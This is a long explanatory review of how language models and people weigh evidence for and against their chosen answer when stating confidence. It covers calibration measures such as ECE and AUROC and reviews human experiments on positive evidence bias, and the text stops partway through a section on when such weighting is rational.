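# Do AI systems overweight confirming evidence when reporting their own confidence?

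## What confidence is and what counts as overweighting confirming evidence

In the study of decisions, confidence is an estimate of how likely one's own answer is to be right. Psychologists have found that people often base this estimate on the evidence for the option they picked and neglect the evidence against it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also report confidence in their answers, and researchers have begun to ask whether those reports show the same bias.

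Suppose a model reads a patient's notes, which contain strong findings for both diagnosis A and diagnosis B. It picks A and reports 90% confidence. That figure is reasonable if the findings for A outweigh those for B by a wide enough margin. It is probably too high if the model based it on the strength of the findings for A and gave little weight to those for B. This matters when an organisation uses confidence figures to decide which cases a model may settle alone. Deferral means handing a case to a person or another system instead of answering it. Escalation is deferral to someone with more authority or skill, and it usually happens when confidence falls below a threshold.

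In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) ran a small test close to this example. Nazzal wrote 45 artificial case descriptions in which Alzheimer-type decline competed with cognitive impairment from depression, and gave them to gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. When the evidence pointed moderately to Alzheimer's but signs of depression conflicted with it, the model chose correctly on 4 of 9 trials (44%) and reported 73% confidence on average. Nine trials are very few, and even a much larger sample would not show why confidence exceeded accuracy, since several different faults can make confidence too high.

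*Confidence and certainty* (Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs, 2016) defines confidence as the probability that a decision is correct. This probability applies to the chosen answer and depends on the information available. Nazzal likewise prompted for the probability that the chosen diagnosis was right, given only the information in the case.

### Reading a model's confidence

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the only candidates are the tokens "A" and "B", with logits 2 and 1, the powers are 7.39 and 2.72, so A gets a probability of 7.39/10.11, or 73%. With two candidates, the probability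 of A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the logit of A minus the logit of B. Adding 4 to both logits therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Token-probability confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its answer token. It suits multiple-choice questions, where one letter stands for the whole answer. In free text, the probability spreads over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

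Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, collected it both as numbers and as phrases such as "Almost certain", and converted the phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the conversion in the prompt, where "Likely" covers 0.6 to 0.7. The format matters a good deal, at least in small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for a rating from 0 to 100 and, separately, for one of five verbal labels. The ratings and labels had a correlation of only 0.13. When the models could skip a question to avoid a penalty for a wrong answer, they skipped 27% of the questions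 they had rated 90 or higher.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" or "yes" when asked whether a given answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) have a model propose an answer and then measure this probability. Implementations normalize it differently. *Inside-Out* (2025) applies the softmax only to the two tokens for "correct" and "incorrect", while *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of the "true" token without renormalizing, so any probability given to tokens that stand for neither answer lowers the score.

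Both P(True) and a follow-up question about confidence show the model an answer, and the model's confidence can depend on whose answer it seems to be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) places the same answer either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message. Ownership bias is higher confidence in an answer when it is presented as the model's own than when it is presented as the user's.

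Researchers can also measure confidence without the model's self-assessment, by asking the same question several times with some randomness in the output and counting how often the answers agree. If 7 of 10 samples give the same answer, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) scores the confidence at 7/10. This measures how stable the answer is, and a model can give the same wrong answer all ten times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement with verbalized confidence and P(True) on 50 hard science questions. Their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19 respectively, but the margins of error were too wide to show which was best. A bias in one of these measures therefore need not appear in the others.

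### Two rules for turning evidence into confidence

The strengths of the evidence for answers A and B are x and y, measured on a common scale, and the model picks the answer with more support. Under the balance-of-evidence rule, confidence depends on the difference between the evidence for the chosen answer and the evidence for its rival. In *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026) write this as f(x − y) when the model chooses A, where f rises with its input and stays between 0 and 1. Under the chosen-evidence rule, confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen answer, so it is f(max(x, y)). Researchers call the evidence for the chosen answer "response-congruent evidence".

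If one patient has evidence of 3 for A and 1 for B, and another has 7 for A and 5 for B, both rules choose A for both patients. The balance-of-evidence rule gives equal confidence for the two, because the balance is 2 in each case. The chosen-evidence rule uses only the evidence for A, which is 3 for the first patient and 7 for the second, so it gives much higher confidence for the second.

The usual standard for confidence is an ideal observer, which updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose A and B are the only possible diagnoses, they are equally likely at the start, and each unit of evidence multiplies the odds of its diagnosis by e. The probability of A is then e³/(e³ + e¹) for the first patient and e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁵) for the second. Both come to 88%, so confidence should be the same for both patients. This result depends on the assumptions. Three findings that all reflect one symptom should not count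 as three units, and Kozyra and colleagues argue that an observer considering more than two possibilities can rationally lean toward the chosen side.

Between the two rules lies a range of mixtures. Mazor, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2023), in *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, separate the difference between the two sides from their sum. Their example is a householder who has to judge whether the kitchen or the living room has more ants: the difference between the rooms bears on the question and the total does not. Suppose confidence nevertheless follows both, with weight a on the difference and weight b on the sum. For a choice of A,

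a(x − y) + b(x + y) = (a + b)x − (a − b)y.

Any positive b thus gives more weight to evidence for the chosen side and less to evidence for the other. With a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, the evidence for A counts in full and the evidence for B counts half, so the two patients score 2.5 and 4.5. When a equals b, the evidence for B drops out, leaving the chosen-evidence rule.

Positive evidence bias is the tendency for confidence to respond more to evidence for the chosen answer than to evidence against it, even though the choice depends on both. In *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012) looked for this bias in people by measuring how small fluctuations in a display shifted their choices and confidence.

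Token probabilities can carry the bias too. A two-way softmax depends only on the difference between two logits, but the network may overweight confirming evidence when it computes those logits. If each logit were a tenth of the square of the evidence, the first patient would produce logits of 0.9 and 0.1, giving 69% confidence, and the second would produce 4.9 and 2.5, giving 92%. The model would still always choose the side with more evidence.

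### Four explanations for confidence that is too high

General overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds the share of correct answers. An observer who weighed the evidence well but added 15 points to every confidence judgment would be overconfident without favouring either side's evidence. Detecting general overconfidence requires comparing average confidence with accuracy over many cases and checking that the gap persists whatever the mix of evidence. Nazzal's model was underconfident overall. Across all cases that had a correct answer, it was right 93.5% of the time and reported 78.4% confidence on average, even though that average includes the overconfident cell.

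Researchers can test a model for positive evidence bias by adding, in separate runs, a finding that supports its chosen diagnosis and an equally strong finding that supports the rival diagnosis. If the model is biased, its confidence will rise more with the first finding than it falls with the second, even though the two findings have equal and opposite effects on which diagnosis it picks.

Choice-supportive bias is a rise in confidence in an answer caused by seeing that one has already chosen it, without any new evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind...* (Kumaran et al., 2025) tested for it by showing models their earlier answer in one condition and hiding it in another. It found that seeing the earlier answer raised confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with this bias could still weigh new evidence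 evenly.

A one-sided search for evidence distorts a model's confidence even when the model weighs what it finds fairly. If it looks up documents, orders tests or lists reasons mainly for A, it will collect mostly evidence for A and become highly confident in A. This effect can be mistaken for positive evidence bias. Mazor and colleagues simulated observers who looked mostly at whichever side seemed more promising. These observers computed their confidence by Bayes' rule from what they had seen, and it still rose with the total evidence on display. The log of a model's searches would reveal such a habit. Another check is to give the model a complete set of evidence that someone else has assembled. If the bias toward A disappears, the search was the cause.

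### What a direct test needs

Most studies of model confidence use a fixed set of questions, so they cannot separate these explanations. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) similarly complain in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that calibration researchers mostly take the input as given and do not ask how confidence should change when the evidence does.

A direct test can vary the two sides separately. If the evidence for A stays at 7 while the evidence for B rises from 1 to 5, the score drops from 6 to 2 under the balance-of-evidence rule but stays at 7 under the chosen-evidence rule. Another test raises both sides together while holding accuracy fixed, as with the two patients above. Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, used two versions of this second design on image-recognition networks. In one, they raised the contrast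 of an image along with its visual noise. In the other, they superimposed two digits, made both stronger, and had the network identify the one with the higher contrast. Researchers using this design need evidence that accuracy was equal, since a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. The human study *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness* reports a Bayes factor of nine to one in favour of equal performance.

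Nazzal's results show why the design matters. Missing information lowered the model's confidence by 4.8 points, while conflicting information lowered it by less than a tenth of a point. This difference may not mean that the model neglected contrary evidence, because the regression also adjusts for each case's distance from the diagnostic boundary, which Nazzal computed from the weighted findings on both sides. If that distance already includes the conflicting findings, conflict would have no further effect even on a model that follows the balance of evidence.

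The test also has to measure confidence separately from the choice. If a model ignores the findings for B when it picks a diagnosis, it has misread the case, which is a different fault from picking well and then neglecting those findings when it reports its confidence. Mazor and colleagues point out that no evidence counts as "for" or "against" a choice until the choice is made. An experimenter should therefore label evidence by the diagnosis it supports, or by whether that diagnosis is true, when analyzing the choice, and relabel it as supporting the chosen or unchosen diagnosis only when analyzing confidence.

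Asking for confidence in a later prompt separates the rating from the answer, but it can introduce choice-supportive bias if the prompt shows the model's previous answer, as the one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* does. Running the test with the answer both shown and hidden controls for this bias. Models may also use the rating scale too coarsely to reveal the small shifts the test is meant to detect. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 75% of ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on just three values.

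### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

Researchers usually grade confidence by its calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it rates at 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group has a gap of 15 points and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

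AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. If three correct answers have confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%, the correct answer has higher confidence in five of the six correct-wrong pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

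A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it is right 70% of the time and always reports 70%, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the reverse case, in which a model reports 100% confidence for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but if half its answers are wrong, its ECE is 49.5 points. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of the first case in practice. On 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly, verbalized confidence had half the ECE of agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068), largely because it stayed near the average success rate. It separated right answers from wrong ones only about half as well as agreement did.

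AUROC also depends on skill at the task. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, note that the same person appears to judge their own answers better on an easy task than on a hard one. They recommend meta-d′, which measures the information in the confidence ratings in the same units as the information behind the choices. A ratio of 0.7 of the first to the second means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost in the confidence ratings.

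Neither the ECE nor the AUROC can show that a model has a positive evidence bias. Suppose there are many patients like each of the two described earlier, in equal numbers, and the model is right 88% of the time on both kinds. It reports 78% confidence when the evidence is 3 against 1 and 98% when it is 7 against 5. Its average confidence is 88%, the same as its accuracy, so it is not overconfident overall. The ECE of 10 points and the AUROC of 0.5 show that its confidence is faulty, but not that the total amount of evidence is the cause. If patients were sent to a doctor whenever confidence fell below 90%, every patient of the first kind would go and none of the second kind would, although the model is wrong equally often about both.

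## Human experiments on evidence for and against a choice

### Listing reasons

In *Reasons for Confidence*, one of the earliest experiments on this question, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. People tend to be overconfident on such questions. The researchers suspected that this is because they attend to evidence for the answer they favour and disregard evidence against it. If so, writing out reasons for and against should make their confidence more accurate.

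In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions, then ten more. Before answering each question in the second set, they filled in a table of reasons for and against both answers and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7. Without the table, they were right 62.9% of the time and gave their answers an average 72.0% probability of being right, a gap of 9.1 points. With the table, they were right 66.9% of the time and gave an average probability of 69.7%, a gap of 2.8 points. Better answers account for 4.0 of the 6.3 points by which the gap shrank, although the rise in accuracy was not statistically reliable by itself.

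Everyone wrote reasons in the second half, so practice could have produced the gain. A second experiment with 200 people addressed this and separated the two kinds of reason. All three groups first answered 30 questions without giving reasons. Then, after choosing an answer, one group wrote the best reason for it, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Calibration error in the table below is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is closely related to the ECE.

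| What people wrote | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting reason | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Calibration error fell by a statistically significant amount only among people who wrote reasons against their choice. Finding a supporting reason also takes effort but made no significant difference, so effort alone does not explain the benefit. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people already have supporting reasons in mind when they judge their confidence.

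They had also expected the group that wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason to improve, and suggested that its contradicting reasons often only qualified the supporting ones. But that group's calibration error fell by 0.006, the same amount as in the contradicting group, and the paper compares each group only with its own baseline. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a supporting reason cancels the benefit of a contradicting one.

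In the tables from the first experiment, reasons for and reasons against both predicted which answer people chose. Confidence correlated with the total strength of the reasons for the chosen answer (0.56) and against the rejected one (0.37), but had almost no correlation with the reasons for the rejected answer (0.03) or against the chosen one (0.00). Taken at face value, these correlations match the chosen-evidence rule, since confidence tracked only the evidence that favored the chosen answer.

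These results are hard to interpret because people produced and rated the reasons themselves. Someone who already leaned toward Rome may have made little effort to find reasons for India, and short, weak reasons will predict very little. Koriat and colleagues point out that they could not stop people from silently choosing an answer before writing their reasons. Asking people for opposing reasons does not always help, either. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), some lawyers had to give reasons why they might fail to achieve their goals in a case, and their calibration did not improve.

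### Reverse correlation

Visual tasks avoid the problem of participants generating their own evidence, because the experimenter can measure exactly what was on the screen. Zylberberg and colleagues used a method called reverse correlation, in which the experimenter adds random fluctuations to a display, records people's responses, and then finds which fluctuations went with which responses.

In their simpler task, five people judged which of two flickering patches was brighter. The brightness of each bar in a patch changed randomly every 40 milliseconds, around an average that was slightly higher for one patch. Participants pressed one of four keys to report their choice and whether their confidence was high or low. For each trial, the researchers subtracted each patch's expected brightness, leaving only the chance fluctuations. They averaged these separately for the chosen and rejected patches,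 then compared high-confidence trials with low-confidence ones.

Fluctuations in the brightness of the two patches predicted the choice about equally, in opposite directions, while confidence depended mainly on the chosen patch. In a simplified example, the chosen patch might be 5 units brighter than expected when a viewer is confident and 2 units brighter when the viewer is not, while the rejected patch is 3 units dimmer in both cases. The rejected patch's dimness would then be associated with the choice but not with confidence.

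Another 19 people watched moving dots for 700 milliseconds and judged whether they were drifting up or down. Upward and downward motion again predicted the choice about equally (p = 0.57 for the difference), but motion in the chosen direction had the larger effect on confidence. The evidence for this effect on confidence is weaker than its later influence might suggest, because the test statistic of 1.84 with 18 degrees of freedom passes the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test. The brightness result is statistically stronger but comes from only five people. In both tasks, confidence depended mostly on roughly the first quarter of a second, while the choice depended on a much longer period.

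Peters and colleagues (2017) looked for the same asymmetry in the brain by recording neural activity from inside the skull while people judged whether a degraded picture showed a face or a house. According to *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* (Boldt, Sun and Desender, 2025), activity associated with each option helped predict the choice, but only activity associated with the selected option predicted confidence.

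Mazor and colleagues found a flaw in the first half of both arguments. Equal weights for the chosen and rejected sides do not prove that a person weighed both. For example, a viewer could look only at the left patch, choosing left when it is bright and right when it is dim. The chosen patch would then be brighter than expected whenever the viewer chose left, and the rejected patch would be dimmer than expected whenever the viewer chose right. Averaged over all trials, the chosen patch would appear to count for the choice and the rejected patch would appear to count equally against it, even though the viewer never looked at the right patch.

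Labelling the patches by the true signal avoids the flaw. The flaw is also less of a problem for the finding about confidence. Mazor and colleagues simulated an observer who attended mostly to one side, chosen at random, and found that it was no more confident when the total evidence was high. They also reproduced the positive evidence bias in new experiments with people.

### Equal accuracy, unequal confidence

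In a second design, which Webb and colleagues also used on image-recognition networks, the experimenter strengthens the signal and the noise together to see whether confidence rises while accuracy stays the same. Koizumi and colleagues (2015) did this with moving dots. According to Samaha and Denison (2022), in *The positive evidence bias in perceptual confidence is unlikely post-decisional*, adding both dots that moved in the correct direction and dots that moved at random raised confidence without changing accuracy. In the difficult condition of one experiment, however, the stronger displays did affect how well people could tell the alternatives apart.

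Samaha, Barrett and colleagues built on that work in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*. Fifteen people saw a striped pattern buried in visual noise for 33 milliseconds, judged whether it tilted left or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers set the stripe contrast for each person at a level that should give about 79% correct answers, then made a weaker version by halving the contrast of both stripes and noise. Confidence was higher for the stronger version (p = 0.008), while accuracy showed no reliable difference. People also answered the stronger version about 30 milliseconds faster, so the experience of deciding may have differed between the two versions.

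The effect has been replicated, and it is small. In *Effects of perceptual and decisional uncertainty on serial dependence in orientation perception*, Little and Clifford (2025) had 33 people turn a bar to match the tilt of a pattern they had just seen. Average confidence was 3.10 out of 4 for strong patterns and 2.92 for weak ones with the same signal-to-noise ratio. The average error was 10.8 degrees for strong patterns and 11.3 for weak ones, but the statistical analysis was inconclusive about whether this difference was real. By another measure, people guessed more often on the weak patterns, so a little of the extra confidence may have been justified.

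A more basic problem is that higher confidence in the stronger display doesn't prove that people neglect evidence against their choice. Halving the contrast of everything halves both the noise and the difference between the evidence for left and the evidence for right, so accuracy stays the same. Someone who follows the balance-of-evidence rule but doesn't allow for the change in noise will therefore be more confident about the stronger display, without neglecting any evidence.

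Suppose the balance of evidence follows a bell curve across trials, with an average of 0.4 in favour of the right answer and a standard deviation of 1. An observer picks whichever side the balance favours and reports high confidence when it exceeds 1 in either direction. This observer is right 66% of the time and highly confident 36% of the time. If the average and standard deviation both double, the observer is still right 66% of the time but is highly confident 64% of the time.

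In *Exploring the Neural Basis of Stimulus-Driven Overconfidence*, Zezelic, Sandhaeger and colleagues (2025) used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, while 37 people judged patterns containing stripes in both directions. Accuracy was about the same for strong and weak patterns, but confidence was higher for the strong ones. The brain signal that distinguished the two choices also had a larger average and spread when the patterns were strong. The researchers concluded that changes in how the brain represents the image can explain the bias without a higher-level habit of ignoring contrary evidence.

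The two designs therefore support each other less than they seem to. If an observer's confidence followed the difference between the evidence for and against a choice, reverse correlation would show equal weights for both, so results from the matched-accuracy design cannot substitute for Zylberberg and colleagues' finding. The matched-accuracy results show that confidence can rise without a rise in accuracy, but they do not show why.

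### Before or after the decision

In most of these experiments, people chose first and rated their confidence a moment later. In between, they might have kept thinking about the evidence for their choice, or remembered it better than the evidence against. Samaha and Denison tested both possibilities with 23 people and the same kind of striped pattern. Participants reported their choice and confidence together with a single key press. In half of the blocks the pattern vanished after 50 milliseconds, and in the other half it stayed on the screen until the person answered.

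The bias persisted when the pattern stayed in view, which rules out faulty memory as the cause in this task. With stronger patterns, people needed less evidence relative to the noise before they reported high confidence, but they were no better or worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The evidence against continued thinking as the cause is less complete, because a person can privately settle on an answer before pressing the key.

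A separate effect is that confidence may lead people to treat later evidence unevenly. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) showed people a brief cloud of moving dots and asked which direction it moved and how confident they were. They then showed a second cloud and asked again. The second cloud always moved in the correct direction, so anyone who had made a mistake had good reason to switch.

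To change confidence without changing accuracy, the researchers varied the share of dots moving the wrong way between 5% and 15% and adjusted the share moving the right way to compensate. In the first study, with 28 people, displays with more dots moving in both directions raised confidence by 2.4 percentage points and barely changed accuracy. People whose confidence rose more also had a larger drop in changes of mind (r = −0.69). This correlation between individuals is weaker evidence than a direct effect of the manipulation, but it also appeared in the other two studies.

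The second study, with 23 people, examined how confidence discourages a change of mind. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves up or down until it hits one of two limits. In this model, confidence could give the first answer a head start or change how fast the total moves when new evidence comes in. A head start is reasonable, because a confident person had probably seen stronger evidence the first time, but a slower response to contrary evidence is harder to defend. The fitted model showed both effects, and the effect on speed was larger.

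In the third study, 25 people did the task during MEG recording. The researchers trained a classifier to predict each left or right choice from brain activity during the first cloud, then used it to track the brain's response to the second. After a confident choice, the signal moved readily toward the true direction when the new dots confirmed that choice and hardly moved when they contradicted it. After a less confident choice, the difference was smaller.

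The design complicates this because the second cloud was always correct, so contrary evidence came only after mistakes and confirming evidence only after right answers. A confident mistake may happen on an unusual trial, such as one where chance movements in the first cloud pointed strongly the wrong way or attention lapsed. Including some misleading second clouds would have made it possible to compare confirming and contrary evidence after the same kind of first answer.

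### Tasks that reverse or remove the bias

The direction of the bias depends on what people are asked to find. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, had 31 hungry people choose between two snacks. In some blocks they picked the snack they would rather eat, and in others the one they would rather avoid. They were more confident choosing what to eat when both snacks were appealing, and more confident choosing what to avoid when both were unappealing. Another 32 people showed the same pattern when comparing two circles of dots. More dots in total raised their confidence when the task was to find the circle with more dots, and lowered it when the task was to find the circle with fewer.

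These reversals fit a positive evidence bias if "evidence" means whatever supports the answer to the question. For example, a sparse circle is good evidence when the question is which circle has fewer dots. The reversals count against the idea that a strong or bright display simply makes people feel sure.

The eye movements suggest that uneven attention causes the bias. People looked longer at the option they were about to choose, whichever question they were answering. Sepulveda and colleagues simulated decisions in which confidence followed the balance of evidence and evidence built up faster for the option being looked at. The simulated confidence rose and fell with the total, as people's did. When they removed the effect of gaze, the total no longer affected confidence. Uneven attention was enough to produce the bias in these simulations, as one-sided search was in those by Mazor and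 colleagues.

Mazor and colleagues used a detection task, in which people said whether either of two patches contained a signal. Brightness in either patch should therefore count in favour of "yes". But people became more confident that a signal was present when one of the patches was unusually dark. They seem to have kept comparing the patches when only the total brightness should have mattered. People make the reverse error when choosing between patches, because the total influences them when it should not. The sizes of the two errors were unrelated across people, which makes a shared cause less likely.

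The largest body of contrary data comes from Boldt and colleagues, who reanalysed nine experiments with 176 people and 82,118 trials. Participants saw eight coloured shapes, judged whether the average colour was red or blue, and rated their confidence. Confidence in a "red" answer depended mostly on how blue the bluest shapes were. If people attended mainly to evidence for their choice, it should have depended mostly on how red the reddest shapes were.

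Their explanation is that people are most sensitive to colours near the boundary between red and blue. In the model, a hue C, measured from the boundary, counts as

E = −1 + 2/(1 + e^(−C/d)),

where a smaller d makes the curve steeper around zero. If d is 0.05, hues of 0.20 and 0.15 become 0.96 and 0.91, which are nearly the same. Hues of 0.05 and 0 become 0.46 and 0. The same step in colour has about eight times the effect near the boundary. In a mostly red display, the shapes nearest the boundary are the bluest, so differences among those shapes have the most influence. This model fitted the data better than one that computed confidence from the supporting shapes alone.

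A preregistered experiment with 32 more people tested the idea by moving the boundary between the two color categories. Participants sorted the same purple displays from blue ones in some blocks and from red ones in others. As the model predicted, the bluish shapes influenced confidence most in the blocks with blue displays, and the reddish shapes did in the blocks with red displays.

In the study by Boldt and colleagues, the opposing shapes also had the most influence on people's choices, so confidence largely followed the same weighting as the choice. A positive evidence bias means that confidence weights the evidence differently from the choice. Red and blue shapes also lie on one scale with a boundary in the middle, whereas the faces and houses, or patches of light, in the earlier tasks supply two separate streams of evidence, each of which can be strong or weak. The results show that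 the bias does not extend to every kind of decision, but they do not overturn the findings from two-stream tasks.

Even with two streams, higher confidence at higher totals may have a cause other than overweighting confirming evidence. In *Experimental Assessment of Choice-Congruent Bias in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Lietard and Desender, 2025), people learned by trial and error which of two fields yielded more fruit. The fields gave 40 and 60 pieces on average in one condition, and 46 and 66 in the other. The difference was 20 in both conditions, and this design avoids the problem with halved contrasts. Of the 48 people analysed, 45 were more confident in the richer condition. Accuracy did not differ reliably overall, although a difference appeared late in each block.

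Although this looks like the chosen-evidence rule, the researchers estimated what each person had come to expect from the two fields and found that the difference between those expectations predicted confidence better than the expectation for the chosen field alone. In their best model of learning, people revised only their estimate of the field they had just chosen, which suggests how both can be true. Suppose someone begins by expecting 50 from each field and soon settles on the better one. Their estimate for that field climbs toward 60 in the poorer condition and 66 in the richer one, while their estimate for the other field stays near 50. The difference between their estimates is then about 10 in the poorer condition and 16 in the richer one, although the true difference is 20 in both.

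### From perception to verbal knowledge

It is well established that when people choose between two separate streams of visual evidence, their confidence can rise with the total amount of evidence while their accuracy stays about the same. Several laboratories have found this with dots, stripes and patches of light. The effect is modest, at 2.4 percentage points in Rollwage and colleagues' first study and about a fifth of a point on a four-point scale in Little and Clifford's. The cause is much less certain. People may discount the evidence against their choice, look at it less, or fail to allow for noisier displays, and most of the experiments fit more than one of these explanations.

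At least one experiment has extended the method from flickering patches to verbal knowledge. In *Symmetrical choices and biased confidence during uncertain personality trait judgments*, people chose between themselves and another person on the basis of four adjectives, and the researchers used ratings of the words in place of brightness. As the title indicates, both sides influenced the choices and confidence was biased. However, the researchers sorted the words by the response given, so the symmetry of the choices is open to the objection that Mazor and colleagues raised about the visual experiments.

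Verbal reasons are also harder to control than visual evidence. An experimenter can make one patch brighter without changing the other, but a new reason to think the Sabines were Roman may also be a reason to think they were not Indian, and two reasons may rest on the same half-remembered fact. Reasons have no natural unit of strength either. The 1980 study used strength ratings from the same people whose confidence the ratings were meant to explain.

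The wording of the confidence question could also matter. Koriat and colleagues wondered whether people would rely on contradicting reasons if asked how likely their answer was to be wrong. The reversal that Sepulveda and colleagues found with snacks and dots makes this plausible. However, their participants changed which option they were looking for, while a person asked about error would still be judging the same answer.

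The study in which people listed reasons is the closest human precedent for verbal questions. Its most useful result comes from an experiment, where asking people for a reason that contradicted their answer improved their calibration and asking for a supporting reason did not. The study's correlations are suggestive, but separating biased weighting of reasons from a biased search for them would require giving people ready-made reasons of known strength.

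## When weighting the chosen answer more heavily is rational

Bayes' rule implies equal confidence about the two patients described earlier only under certain assumptions about how evidence arises and which diagnoses are possible. Under other assumptions, evidence for the chosen answer should count more. Researchers have therefore disagreed about whether the human bias is a mental shortcut or a sensible calculation applied to the wrong problem.

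### A shortcut and the wiring that could produce it

*Heuristic use of perceptual evidence leads to dissociation* (Maniscalco, Peters and Lau, 2016) treats the bias as a shortcut and derives an odd prediction from it. A person sees two noisy patches and says which one contains stripes. Stripes on the left always have the same contrast, while stripes on the right have one of five contrasts. Suppose the evidence for "right" is about 1 when the right-hand stripes are faint and about 3 when they are strong. To answer "left" by mistake, the person must by chance have evidence for "left" above 1 when the stripes are faint and above 3 when they are strong. Under the chosen-evidence rule, confidence in mistaken "left" answers therefore rises as the right-hand stripes get stronger. Confidence in correct "left" answers stays the same, because those answers come from trials with left-hand stripes, whose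 contrast doesn't change. As the task gets easier, confidence therefore becomes worse at separating correct "left" answers from mistaken ones. The balance-of-evidence rule predicts no such decline.

Four people did about 4,000 trials each, and the predicted pattern appeared in the group (p = 0.001) but was statistically reliable in only two of the four individually. In a second experiment, four people wagered between one and four points on each answer and learned at once whether they had won. Two of them showed no sign of the pattern. Maniscalco and colleagues concluded that ignoring contrary evidence is a habit people can drop, at least in some cases, rather than a fixed limit of the brain. The evidence for this is weak because the comparison is between two small groups and the instructions mistakenly told people to match their wager to their chance of being right, when the most profitable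 policy was to wager all four points on any answer more likely right than wrong.

The shortcut may serve people well outside the laboratory, where the alternatives are many and there may be nothing to see at all. An observer could then reasonably compare the chosen option with "nothing there" and forget the rest. Suppose the evidence for A averages m when A is present and 0 when nothing is, and varies around both averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If A and "nothing" are equally likely at the start, the odds of A against nothing are

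e^(mx − m²/2),

where x is the evidence for A. The evidence for B does not appear in the formula, which is the chosen-evidence rule exactly. It correctly answers the question of whether A is present. The participants, however, had to judge which of two patches held the stripes, knowing that one of them always did.

*Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way the brain could produce this pattern. In the simulation, one unit adds up the evidence for "left" and another independently adds up the evidence for "right". A second pair of units computes the difference between the two totals, as neurons could do if each side inhibited the other. The simulation makes a choice when one of these differences reaches a threshold. Evidence keeps accumulating for a moment after the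 choice, and confidence is then based on the chosen side's total, without subtracting the other side's. The researchers compared this with a control version in which confidence is based on the difference.

Only the main version reproduced the pattern from the striped patches. Both versions could match the rise in confidence that Koizumi and colleagues found with denser clouds of moving dots. But the control version matched it only if the denser display produced 68% more noise, compared with 9% for the main version. The control version also predicted that people would answer about 55 milliseconds faster with the denser display, while the main version predicted 13. People answered about 9 milliseconds faster.

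One doubt about the matched-accuracy experiments is that people might follow the balance of evidence and merely fail to allow for noisier displays. In this simulation, that explanation fits the confidence ratings only when it predicts speed badly, though a different model of how evidence accumulates might do better. The wiring explains how confidence could come not to depend on evidence for the rival answer, but it doesn't show whether that is a mistake.

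### Evidence that varies more for the true answer

In *A decision-congruent heuristic gives superior metacognitive sensitivity under realistic variance assumptions* (2020), Miyoshi and Lau questioned an assumption behind the balance-of-evidence rule. In the usual model, the evidence for the true answer and the evidence for the false one vary by the same amount. They argued that with natural stimuli, the evidence for the true answer tends to vary more.

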